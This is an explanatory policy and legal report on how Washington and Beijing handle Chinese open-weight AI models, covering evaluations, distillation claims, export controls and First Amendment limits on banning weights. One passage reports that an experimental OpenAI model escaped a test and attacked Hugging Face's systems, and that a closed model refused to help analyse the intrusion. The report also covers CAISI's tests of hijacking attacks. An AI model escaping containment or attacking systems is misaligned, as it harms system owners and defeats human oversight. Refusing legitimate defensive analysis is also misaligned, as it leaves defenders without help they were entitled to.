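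Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, had narrowed the gap with American models in June when it released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. The testers ran the downloaded weights on their own servers and combined the results using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. GLM-5.2 trailed current American models in hacking and programming but kept up with them in science and school mathematics, where all the models scored near the maximum.

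| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

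GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks better than DeepSeek's models had. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

CAISI cautions that these results understate how easily someone could misuse the model, since anyone who runs it can remove its safeguards. For open-weight models, the capability scores are a better guide to the danger from deliberate misuse. The hijacking results matter more to honest users. DeepSeek and Z.ai had very different hijacking results, but a rule that covered all Chinese models would treat them alike.

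### The distillation dispute

Officials focused on how Moonshot had made K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said Moonshot had obtained advanced American chips, both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models.

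Distillation is also a common and legal way to make small, cheap models, so the administration had to say which kind it objected to. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios praising legitimate distillation and condemning "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The two differ mainly in how a developer gets the answers it trains on. In the covert kind, it might, for instance, open fraudulent accounts or evade a block. This distinction allowed officials to threaten Chinese companies while still supporting open-weight models in general.

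Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had come out too late to affect K3. Fable was also offline for part of June because of the Commerce Department's order. But Lambert's objection applies only to Fable, and Moonshot could have used older models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from his company's.

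China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge outright and argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026).

Later evidence suggests that at least one Chinese laboratory depended on distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.ai had fallen behind on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. This is not evidence about K3, but it suggests that closed developers can slow their Chinese competitors without any new law. The effect has limits, since Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, a smaller model that the company says performs as well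 as models about three or four times its size.

*Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that Anthropic should go to the International Trade Commission if it can prove theft. The commission is a US agency that can bar infringing imports and order companies to stop selling them. Moonshot could then contest the evidence before any penalty, but an order against imports would do little about copies Americans had already downloaded.

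### The Entity List

K3 revived ideas that officials had rejected a year earlier. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration considered four measures in 2025: an Entity List designation for several Chinese laboratories, a security advisory, an order on hosting and a supply-chain rule. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) described rumours of a new White House move the day before K3 appeared.

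The Entity List restricts what can be sent to a listed company, and an American who downloads K3 sends Moonshot nothing. Axios therefore overstated the list's effect when it wrote that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access" to a laboratory's models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* calls it a "puzzling idea" to use export controls against what Americans obtain from abroad.

Z.ai's record shows that putting a company on the Entity List does little to stop downloads of its models. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2, and CAISI, which belongs to the same department that runs the list, downloaded the model from Hugging Face. Two American programming tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have also incorporated Z.ai's models. The listing didn't keep investors away either. Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value had risen to about $65 billion by July.

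A listing could still hurt Moonshot, because the company needs chips to train its next model. Some American firms might also stop using K3 out of caution, and engineers would need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished technology.

The government has so far been reluctant to blacklist Chinese AI developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (CSIS, 2026) found that BIS had made no additions since October 2025. *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (Schwartz) reported that in July an administration official described talks about blacklisting Moonshot as preliminary.

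BIS started adding companies to the Entity List again in November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) names seven companies, and Moonshot is not among them. All seven are in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and BIS considered them likely to divert advanced chips to unauthorised users.

By then BIS had chosen a different way to restrict Moonshot's computing power. A licensing rule that took effect on 19 November should make it harder for Chinese companies to rent large numbers of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it would expect to need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. That would delay K3's successors but would not affect K3's availability.

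### Sanctions

On the same day Kratsios made his accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation.

Sanctions could go further than a listing because they can forbid Americans to do any business with a company. They could therefore end Moonshot's American sales of hosted access to K3. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's revenue from hosted access has tripled since K3's release.

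US measures could also disrupt hosting by American cloud companies. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If the Treasury banned such agreements, a large American host would have to drop K3 or break the licence.

A start-up below that revenue limit could download K3 without signing anything or paying. To stop it, the Treasury would have to treat using a free file as a forbidden transaction, which would be hard to defend because the emergency-powers act exempts informational materials.

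### Rules for companies that host the model

K3 is so large that most American businesses will rent it from a cloud provider, so rules on hosting could affect much of its use. NVIDIA, for example, lists K3 in its model catalogue.

The order that the White House considered in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Hardly any company could honestly give such a guarantee, so the order might have worked much like a ban. It would also have reversed current practice. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Microsoft's documentation says the open-weight Chinese models it offers "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the customer to assess the risks.

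The Commerce Department could instead use its powers over foreign information technology to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services and its software had deep access to customers' computers. In January 2025 the department issued a broader rule that banned certain connected-car technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

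The Kaspersky argument fits Moonshot's own hosted service better than it fits the weights. Someone who runs K3 on American machines sends no data to China, and Moonshot cannot alter the file from Beijing. Officials would have to argue that the weights themselves are dangerous, and there is some evidence for this. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

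A rule modelled on the one for cars would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks what would happen to an American company running one on its own servers, a version that an American start-up had improved, or an altered version hosted in Europe. Exempting altered versions would make the rule easy to evade, but covering them would affect American products built on Chinese models.

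The administration also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After protests from Silicon Valley, it dropped the harsher options for now and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report. Industry officials had not expected strong action before Xi Jinping's visit in September anyway.

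### Limits on government purchasing

According to Sharma, every restriction that Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through what the government itself buys or uses. Sharma reports that the defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

The Pentagon also keeps a blacklist of "Chinese military companies" that limits what it may buy from them. On 8 June 2026 it added several technology companies, including Baidu and Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen open-weight models. China responded two weeks later with restrictions on 56 American organisations, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

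A purchasing ban avoids the problem of copies, because an agency can search its own computers and delete any it finds. The ban can also influence the private sector if it covers contractors. A supplier that has to prove it used no Chinese model on a military project may decide to avoid Chinese models on all its projects. But foreigners and companies with no government work can ignore such a ban.

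Broader bans are still proposals. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill has not become law, though the Atlantic Council sees it as a forerunner of the ideas officials discussed in July. Sharma doubts that the government could lawfully ban downloads at all.

### The industry letters and the case for testing

Within days of Bessent's threat, two groups of companies wrote to oppose restrictions. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies said that losing models still available to foreign competitors would "function as a tax on intelligence". Nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey of Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products.

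The larger companies followed two days later with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than 230 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are very hard for outsiders to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to deal with unlawful distillation through narrower laws.

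A break-in at Hugging Face that July supports the point about defenders. An experimental OpenAI model had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion, the model's safeguards blocked the request because it resembled a hacking attempt. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, although an equally capable American open model might have done just as well.

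The larger companies' letter does not mention China or address specific worries about Chinese models, such as hidden flaws or political bias. Its signatories also did not agree on everything. CEPA notes that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had called for official guidance that would make Chinese open-weight models legally riskier to use. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants the government to prevent distillation by Chinese companies and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

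Other writers favour testing first and restricting selectively. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that CAISI regularly test Chinese models, publish the results and help write standards for trustworthy ones, at a cost of about $60 million a year. Cloud companies and large customers could adopt the standards voluntarily, and the government could add them to its contracts. The Commerce Department could then use the results to decide which models and uses to restrict. Businesses and allies would be more likely to accept restrictions based on published evidence, and courts would be more likely to uphold them.

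That article also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking makes that prediction less certain on security, but the model's answers to biology questions would still count against it.

*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes applying the same tests to American and Chinese models and keeping any that fail off the US market. China could hardly object in principle, since it already screens models before developers can offer them to the Chinese public. The proposal also includes withdrawing a model if later tests reveal a flaw, but withdrawing an open-weight model would be effective only against companies that host it.

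American officials depend on the developer's timetable to test a Chinese model before its weights are released. CAISI and its British partner could test K3 in time because Moonshot sold hosted access before publishing the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, but CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the model became available to anyone.

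## China's 2026 draft export controls on AI models

The Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi K3, but the United States could not. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can certainly prevent Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. Because Beijing allowed the release of K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, Webster infers that officials did not see them as an unacceptable risk. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would require a Chinese laboratory to get a licence before publishing some of its strongest models, but officials promised to grant the licence automatically.

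### The July talks and Xi's speech

The Commerce Ministry had been discussing such limits with the industry since about June. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported on 8 July that the ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including unreleased ones. One person familiar with the talks said officials had also considered treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Two said the restrictions might apply only to future models.

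OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a more specific account from the Financial Times. Officials asked the companies about limiting foreigners' ability to download weights, but would still let customers abroad use the models and services.

A ban on foreign downloads alone would have the same weakness as the "US only" label on PGP. However, Chinese websites could screen visitors better than American websites could, because people in China have to verify their identity to get online and to use the main platforms.

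At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed going further. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive models would be barred from public release or kept for domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists a bar on public release among the options in the ministry's talks, but Reuters attributes the idea to the roundtable.

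According to Reuters, Chinese officials feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to find and exploit flaws in Chinese software. *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, interprets the talks as a sign of concern about what China's own models could do to computer systems. Beijing also wanted to keep valuable technology and companies at home. In April it had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.

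On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was about making AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concluded in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

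### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that nobody may export a prohibited technology from China under any circumstances. For restricted technologies, other Chinese laws set out how officials decide whether to allow an export.

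The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The table lists the main entries relevant to models. Its sources are the ministry's answers to reporters, published in full in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) ("Two ministries plan to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power"), and an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises that explanation.

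| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law | Models trained on "important data", whatever their size |
| Agents | High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above a set level of performance |
| Hacking | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |

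Yuyuan Tantian also gave thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same one BIS used in 2025, but on its own it would not cover many of the models that Chinese laboratories now publish. Like K3, these models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train them. By BIS's method of counting, a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token would need about 330 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than 20 times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The parameter threshold would cover some of these models, including K3.

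A developer could respond by building a smaller model, but it would still be in the top ten if it performed well enough. This threshold is the hardest to plan for because a company can work out a model's size and training compute in advance, but can't know how the model will rank until training ends. The ranking would also depend on which tests officials used, and it would change over time. A model could drop out of the top ten when competitors released better ones, much as closed models would have become exempt from the 2025 US rule once someone published a stronger open one.

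The hacking entries could eventually matter more than the thresholds. The ministry presented these entries as controls on particular technologies, but they might also cover a general-purpose model that can write working malware. If officials read them that way, the draft would prohibit publishing such a model, even if its developer never used core data.

### How the draft treats openness

The Commerce Ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* ("Commerce Ministry explains the revision of its export catalogue"), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026) describe how the ministry would apply this test to a restricted model.

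| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment once the catalogue takes effect |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| A lightweight version running on a local device | Not an export of the model |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | An export that can get an automatic licence |
| Other local deployment abroad, such as on a customer's servers | An export, with no promise of an automatic licence |
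| A new open-source release | An export that gets an automatic licence |
| Weights already published as open source | Outside the controls |

Under the draft, a Chinese company could keep selling hosted access to a restricted model worldwide. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position on hosted access against Anthropic in June.

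The Chinese draft excludes technology that is already public, much as section 734.7 of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) does. The EAR leaves unclear whether the first upload needs a licence, but the Chinese ministries treat it as an export that does. They do not control the weights after release. The State Department argued for much the same distinction when it told Defense Distributed to take down its gun files.

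Like the 2025 US rule, the draft would make it easier to publish a model's weights for everyone than to give them to one company. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to install a restricted closed model on a German bank's servers would have to apply for a licence and might not get one. If it published the same weights for anyone to download, it would get a licence automatically, and the bank could then install the model without permission from Beijing. Unlike the US rule, though, the draft would still require a licence for publication.

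The automatic licence would presumably not help a developer whose model fell into a prohibited category, since the catalogue allows no exports of prohibited technology. It is also unclear which releases would count as open source, because the ministry did not define the term in its answers to reporters. Some Chinese developers attach conditions to their weights, as Moonshot does with K3, and a strict official could decide that such a model is not open source and require an ordinary licence.

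### What an automatic licence would give Beijing

The ministry said exporters with an automatic licence could in most cases go ahead as soon as they had filed ("即报即出"). Officials would therefore learn which company was about to publish which model, but would have little time to act. They could not run tests like those CAISI and its British partner ran on K3 unless the developer filed well in advance or gave them the model earlier.

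But the licence would be easy to tighten. Once a technology is on the restricted list, officials could add a waiting period or a safety test, or end automatic licences for open releases. They could also move a class of models to the prohibited list. The ministry has promised to keep adjusting the catalogue, though the example it gave was removing outdated technology. A similar change would be much harder for BIS, which would probably face a free-speech challenge.

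It is debatable how much new power the draft controls would give the government. Officials could already tell the heads of Alibaba or Z.ai not to publish a model, and the companies would be unwise to refuse. But an informal request covers only the developers officials have thought to contact. A licensing rule would also apply to university groups and start-ups they had never heard of, and would make developers responsible for coming forward.

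Tighter licensing would also require officials to identify which models are dangerous. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials will sometimes get this wrong, and a dangerous model they let through will spread worldwide. Officials could use the size and rank thresholds to choose which models to review, but not to judge how much harm each one could do.

### Registration before the final rules

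The licensing system would start only when the revised catalogue takes effect. Until then, the announcement requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register with the Commerce Ministry first. This requirement began on 16 October and also covers exports already under way by then. Exporters must decide for themselves whether the requirement applies to them.

They must register in four situations: when they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, when they license it for use abroad, when a foreign party becomes its owner or controller, or when the ministry tells them to. The announcement does not list open-source releases. But on a literal reading, an open-source licence is a licence for use abroad, because it lets people in every country use the developer's copyrighted work. The exclusion for public technology would not apply before the upload, since the weights are still private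 then.

The registration form is a reason to doubt this reading. It has fields for the recipient, destination country and expected value of the export, but an open release has no particular recipient and usually no price. The ministries seem to have designed the form for ordinary contracts between two companies.

The companies' behaviour suggests that the rules do cover open releases. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese AI company, had registered and obtained the right to release models as open source and license them abroad. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) ("DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration to take AI models abroad"), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, adds that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it has not yet released. MiniMax probably would not have registered open releases in advance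 if it were sure they were exempt, but it may have just been cautious. A company that is unsure has good reason to register, because the ministry can demand registration anyway under the fourth heading.

Some English-language reports described these registrations as approvals. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), for example, refers to China's "new approval for global use" of the models. The announcement gives no grounds for refusing a registration, so the requirement looks more like a duty to notify officials than a need for their approval. A company might still wait if an official asked it to. The main account of the registrations comes from state-affiliated media, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about it.

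Chinese laboratories kept publishing after the announcement. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the weights of Z.ai's new model were available to download. Two days earlier DeepSeek had released the software it uses to run its models, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) ("DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed open-source release and overseas licensing"). These releases came within a week of the announcement, when companies had little to do beyond registering, so they are weak evidence of what laboratories will do under the final rules. The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November. Their announcement set no date for the final catalogue, and companies must keep registering until it takes effect.

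### Is Beijing protecting open release or preparing to end it?

Chinese officials and state media say the draft protects open release. Yuyuan Tantian noted that the ministry had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would, and argued that the aim was to draw clear boundaries. An unnamed analyst at a Chinese brokerage told 财联社 that it had become clearer how general-purpose open models could be released abroad, which might reassure foreign customers worried about legal risk. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade law professor Cui Fan defended the revision as routine and similar to what the United States, the EU and Japan do.

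China also gains a lot from open releases. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argues that Beijing cannot match American computing power, so it publishes models and lets developers around the world improve them. Webster adds that Chinese start-ups are short of chips to serve their users. When the start-ups publish a model's weights, other companies can run it on their own machines. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to poorer countries, which helped Chinese companies enter those markets and made customers dependent on their other technology. Beijing would lose some of that influence if it stopped open releases.

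Other observers think the draft prepares for a halt. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS in October, Vivek Chilukuri saw the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open-weight models. Catherine Thorbecke was more cautious, writing in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not cutting off its models now but was making clear that it could. The July talks support this view, because officials were then considering limits on the same downloads they now propose to license automatically. The draft would also give companies a small reason to keep their best models closed, since they could sell hosted access abroad without a licence.

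The draft fits Webster's view that Beijing has not made up its mind better than it fits either of these readings. If Beijing had decided to end open releases soon, it would have had little reason to promise automatic licences or to let state-affiliated media celebrate two registrations within a week. If it only wanted to protect open releases, it could have exempted new ones altogether, as BIS did in 2025. A licence that officials can tighten later lets them put off the decision.

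Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would lead Beijing to stop open releases. The strongest models need expensive hardware, and the authorities already watch the platforms a dissident would need to reach the public. Beijing is more likely to act over a model that could seriously threaten Chinese computer systems, and the two hacking entries in the draft suggest that officials are already thinking about such a model.

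## Whether US courts would allow a ban on publishing weights

No US court appears to have decided whether the government can stop a company from publishing a model's weights. Much would depend on the order's terms. BIS might ban the open release of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold it chose in 2025. Or it might delay one model's release for 60 days because the model failed a test for a hazard such as hacking. In either case, a judge would normally ask whether a statute allows the order before turning to the Constitution.

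### Export law

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is the government's best starting point for a ban. Cremean writes that its drafters kept it broad so that agencies could interpret it expansively. A model that is good at hacking has both civilian and military uses, which is the combination the act was written for.

BIS would probably impose the ban through a regulation that narrowed the exclusion for published material, as section 734.7(c) did for files used to 3D-print guns. It would probably impose the hold through an is-informed letter, which would leave the exclusion in place. The ban would then have a firmer basis in the regulations than the hold, even though it is broader.

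The developer could argue against either order that BIS was using an export law to stop Americans from publishing to other Americans, but it would struggle to get a judge to consider this. ECRA exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a court could not strike down the order merely because BIS had reasoned badly. The developer could claim that officials had gone entirely beyond their powers, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court compared that kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a long, desperate throw in American football. The developer could also publish anyway and raise the objection as a defence if prosecuted, but its executives would risk prison. Its best argument would probably be a constitutional one.

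### Emergency powers and the exemption for information

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would be a weaker basis for a ban. It lets the President restrict property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. An American company's unpublished weights may involve no foreign interest.

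IEEPA also gives the President no power to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 after officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to newer media such as CD-ROMs, covering information "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

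President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, failed because of the exemption. In September 2020 the Commerce Department forbade American companies to distribute the app or host its services. The government's lawyers said the ban covered only transactions between businesses. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington wrote that this argument "fails to grapple with IEEPA's text", in an opinion quoted by Treasury & Risk (2020). Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania also considered the ban's effect on users rather than relying on the government's description of it, according to ASIL Insights (2021). More than 100 million Americans would have lost a way to exchange videos and messages. By December both judges had blocked all the restrictions.

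To ban publishing weights under IEEPA, the government would have to argue that weights are not information, because the ban would directly restrict the export of a file. It might call them a machine component, but the exemption for information applies "regardless of format", which makes that argument difficult. The exemption excludes exports already controlled under certain export laws. If BIS had lawfully listed the weights, the exemption might not protect them, but the government would then have little need for IEEPA. Developers could also challenge an agency's IEEPA order under the Administrative Procedure Act, as TikTok did, but they cannot use that Act to challenge an order under ECRA.

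The Supreme Court interpreted IEEPA again in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Six of the nine justices held that the act does not let the President impose tariffs. The majority pointed out that raising revenue is not among the nine things IEEPA says the President may do. This part of their reasoning helps the government, because prohibiting exports is on that list.

Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic and political importance. They saw no exception for emergencies. They noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly half a century, and a developer could make a similar argument against using export law to ban a whole class of published software. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports restricting dangerous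 models but expects the doctrine to require new legislation first. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed with Lawfare why the executive branch has no clear authority to make developers submit models before release.

The doctrine is less of a threat to export controls than to tariffs, though, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, and Roberts relied heavily on that. The other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, and the three dissenters would not have applied it to foreign affairs. A developer would therefore need to win over at least two more justices. It would have some chance against the ban on all large open-weight models, but very little against a 60-day hold on one such model.

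### Are weights speech?

If a statute allows the order, the next issue is whether the First Amendment protects weights. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Lower courts have protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, as in Bernstein's and Junger's encryption cases.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because their main function is to make a machine act. The article shows the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python programming can follow the code, but even an expert cannot read any meaning in the weights, which are a list of numbers.

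Rozenshtein also borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, the First Amendment would protect everything, since any object or act conveys information about itself. Mark and Scher agree about weights but think courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train them, which engineers write, discuss and teach.

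Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that the First Amendment protects a language model's weights because they represent an enormous collection of human writing, which developers choose with care. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do much of the curating. Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read weights, because they also cannot view a digital photograph until a program decodes it.

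The comparison with photographs is the weaker part of this argument. Decoding a photograph reproduces the picture someone took, whereas a model produces text its developer has never seen. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars note that ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed. The point about curation is stronger, since developers do make editorial choices, but an order based on a model's hacking ability would not target those choices.

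Researchers have a more practical claim, because publishing weights lets others check their results, and some scientists study the weights themselves with special software. In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the Commerce Department that controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein replies that even if the First Amendment protects scientific data, people mostly use weights to run models and seldom to describe the world.

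The answer may depend on who publishes and why, as the Third Circuit suggested in the New Jersey gun-file case. A university group that posts a small model alongside a paper on how it learned grammar has a good claim to be communicating research, while a company that releases a model with trillions of parameters to attract cloud customers has a weaker one. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment could protect someone who published weights as a protest against AI regulation, although the government might still win. Users may have rights too. The government could not ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code, and a ban on weights that kept people from using a model might face the same objection. Rozenshtein thinks this rarely matters because most people use hosted models, but a hospital that cannot send its records to another company could not use a hosted model to process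 them.

Salib, writing about what models produce, suggests weaker protection, like that which courts give to loudspeakers and other tools for speech. The functional argument seems better for a large commercial release, but the government could not count on it. A judge could also avoid the issue by assuming that weights are speech and asking whether the order would be lawful anyway.

### Prior restraint, licensing and the O'Brien test

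Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979, a judge did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

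Licensing schemes are also prior restraints, but courts accept some of them. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have required: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. Schemes that apply regardless of what is said, such as permits for events in a park, don't need all four.

The government would prefer the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. The test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, applies when the government regulates conduct and restricts speech only as a side effect. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. It may not restrict more speech than that interest requires, but courts do not insist on the least restrictive method available. An appeals court used a similar test in 2001 to uphold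 a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

Courts apply strict scrutiny when the government restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

| Test | Ban on all open-weight models above 10²⁶ operations | 60-day hold on one model that failed a hazard test |
|---|---|---|
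| Standard from the Pentagon Papers case | Would fail, because most of the models would pose no proven danger | Would probably fail unless the test showed a specific and immediate danger |
| Safeguards for licensing | Would fail if developers had no way to win approval | Could pass with a published test, a fixed end date and quick access to a judge |
| O'Brien | Uncertain | Would probably pass |
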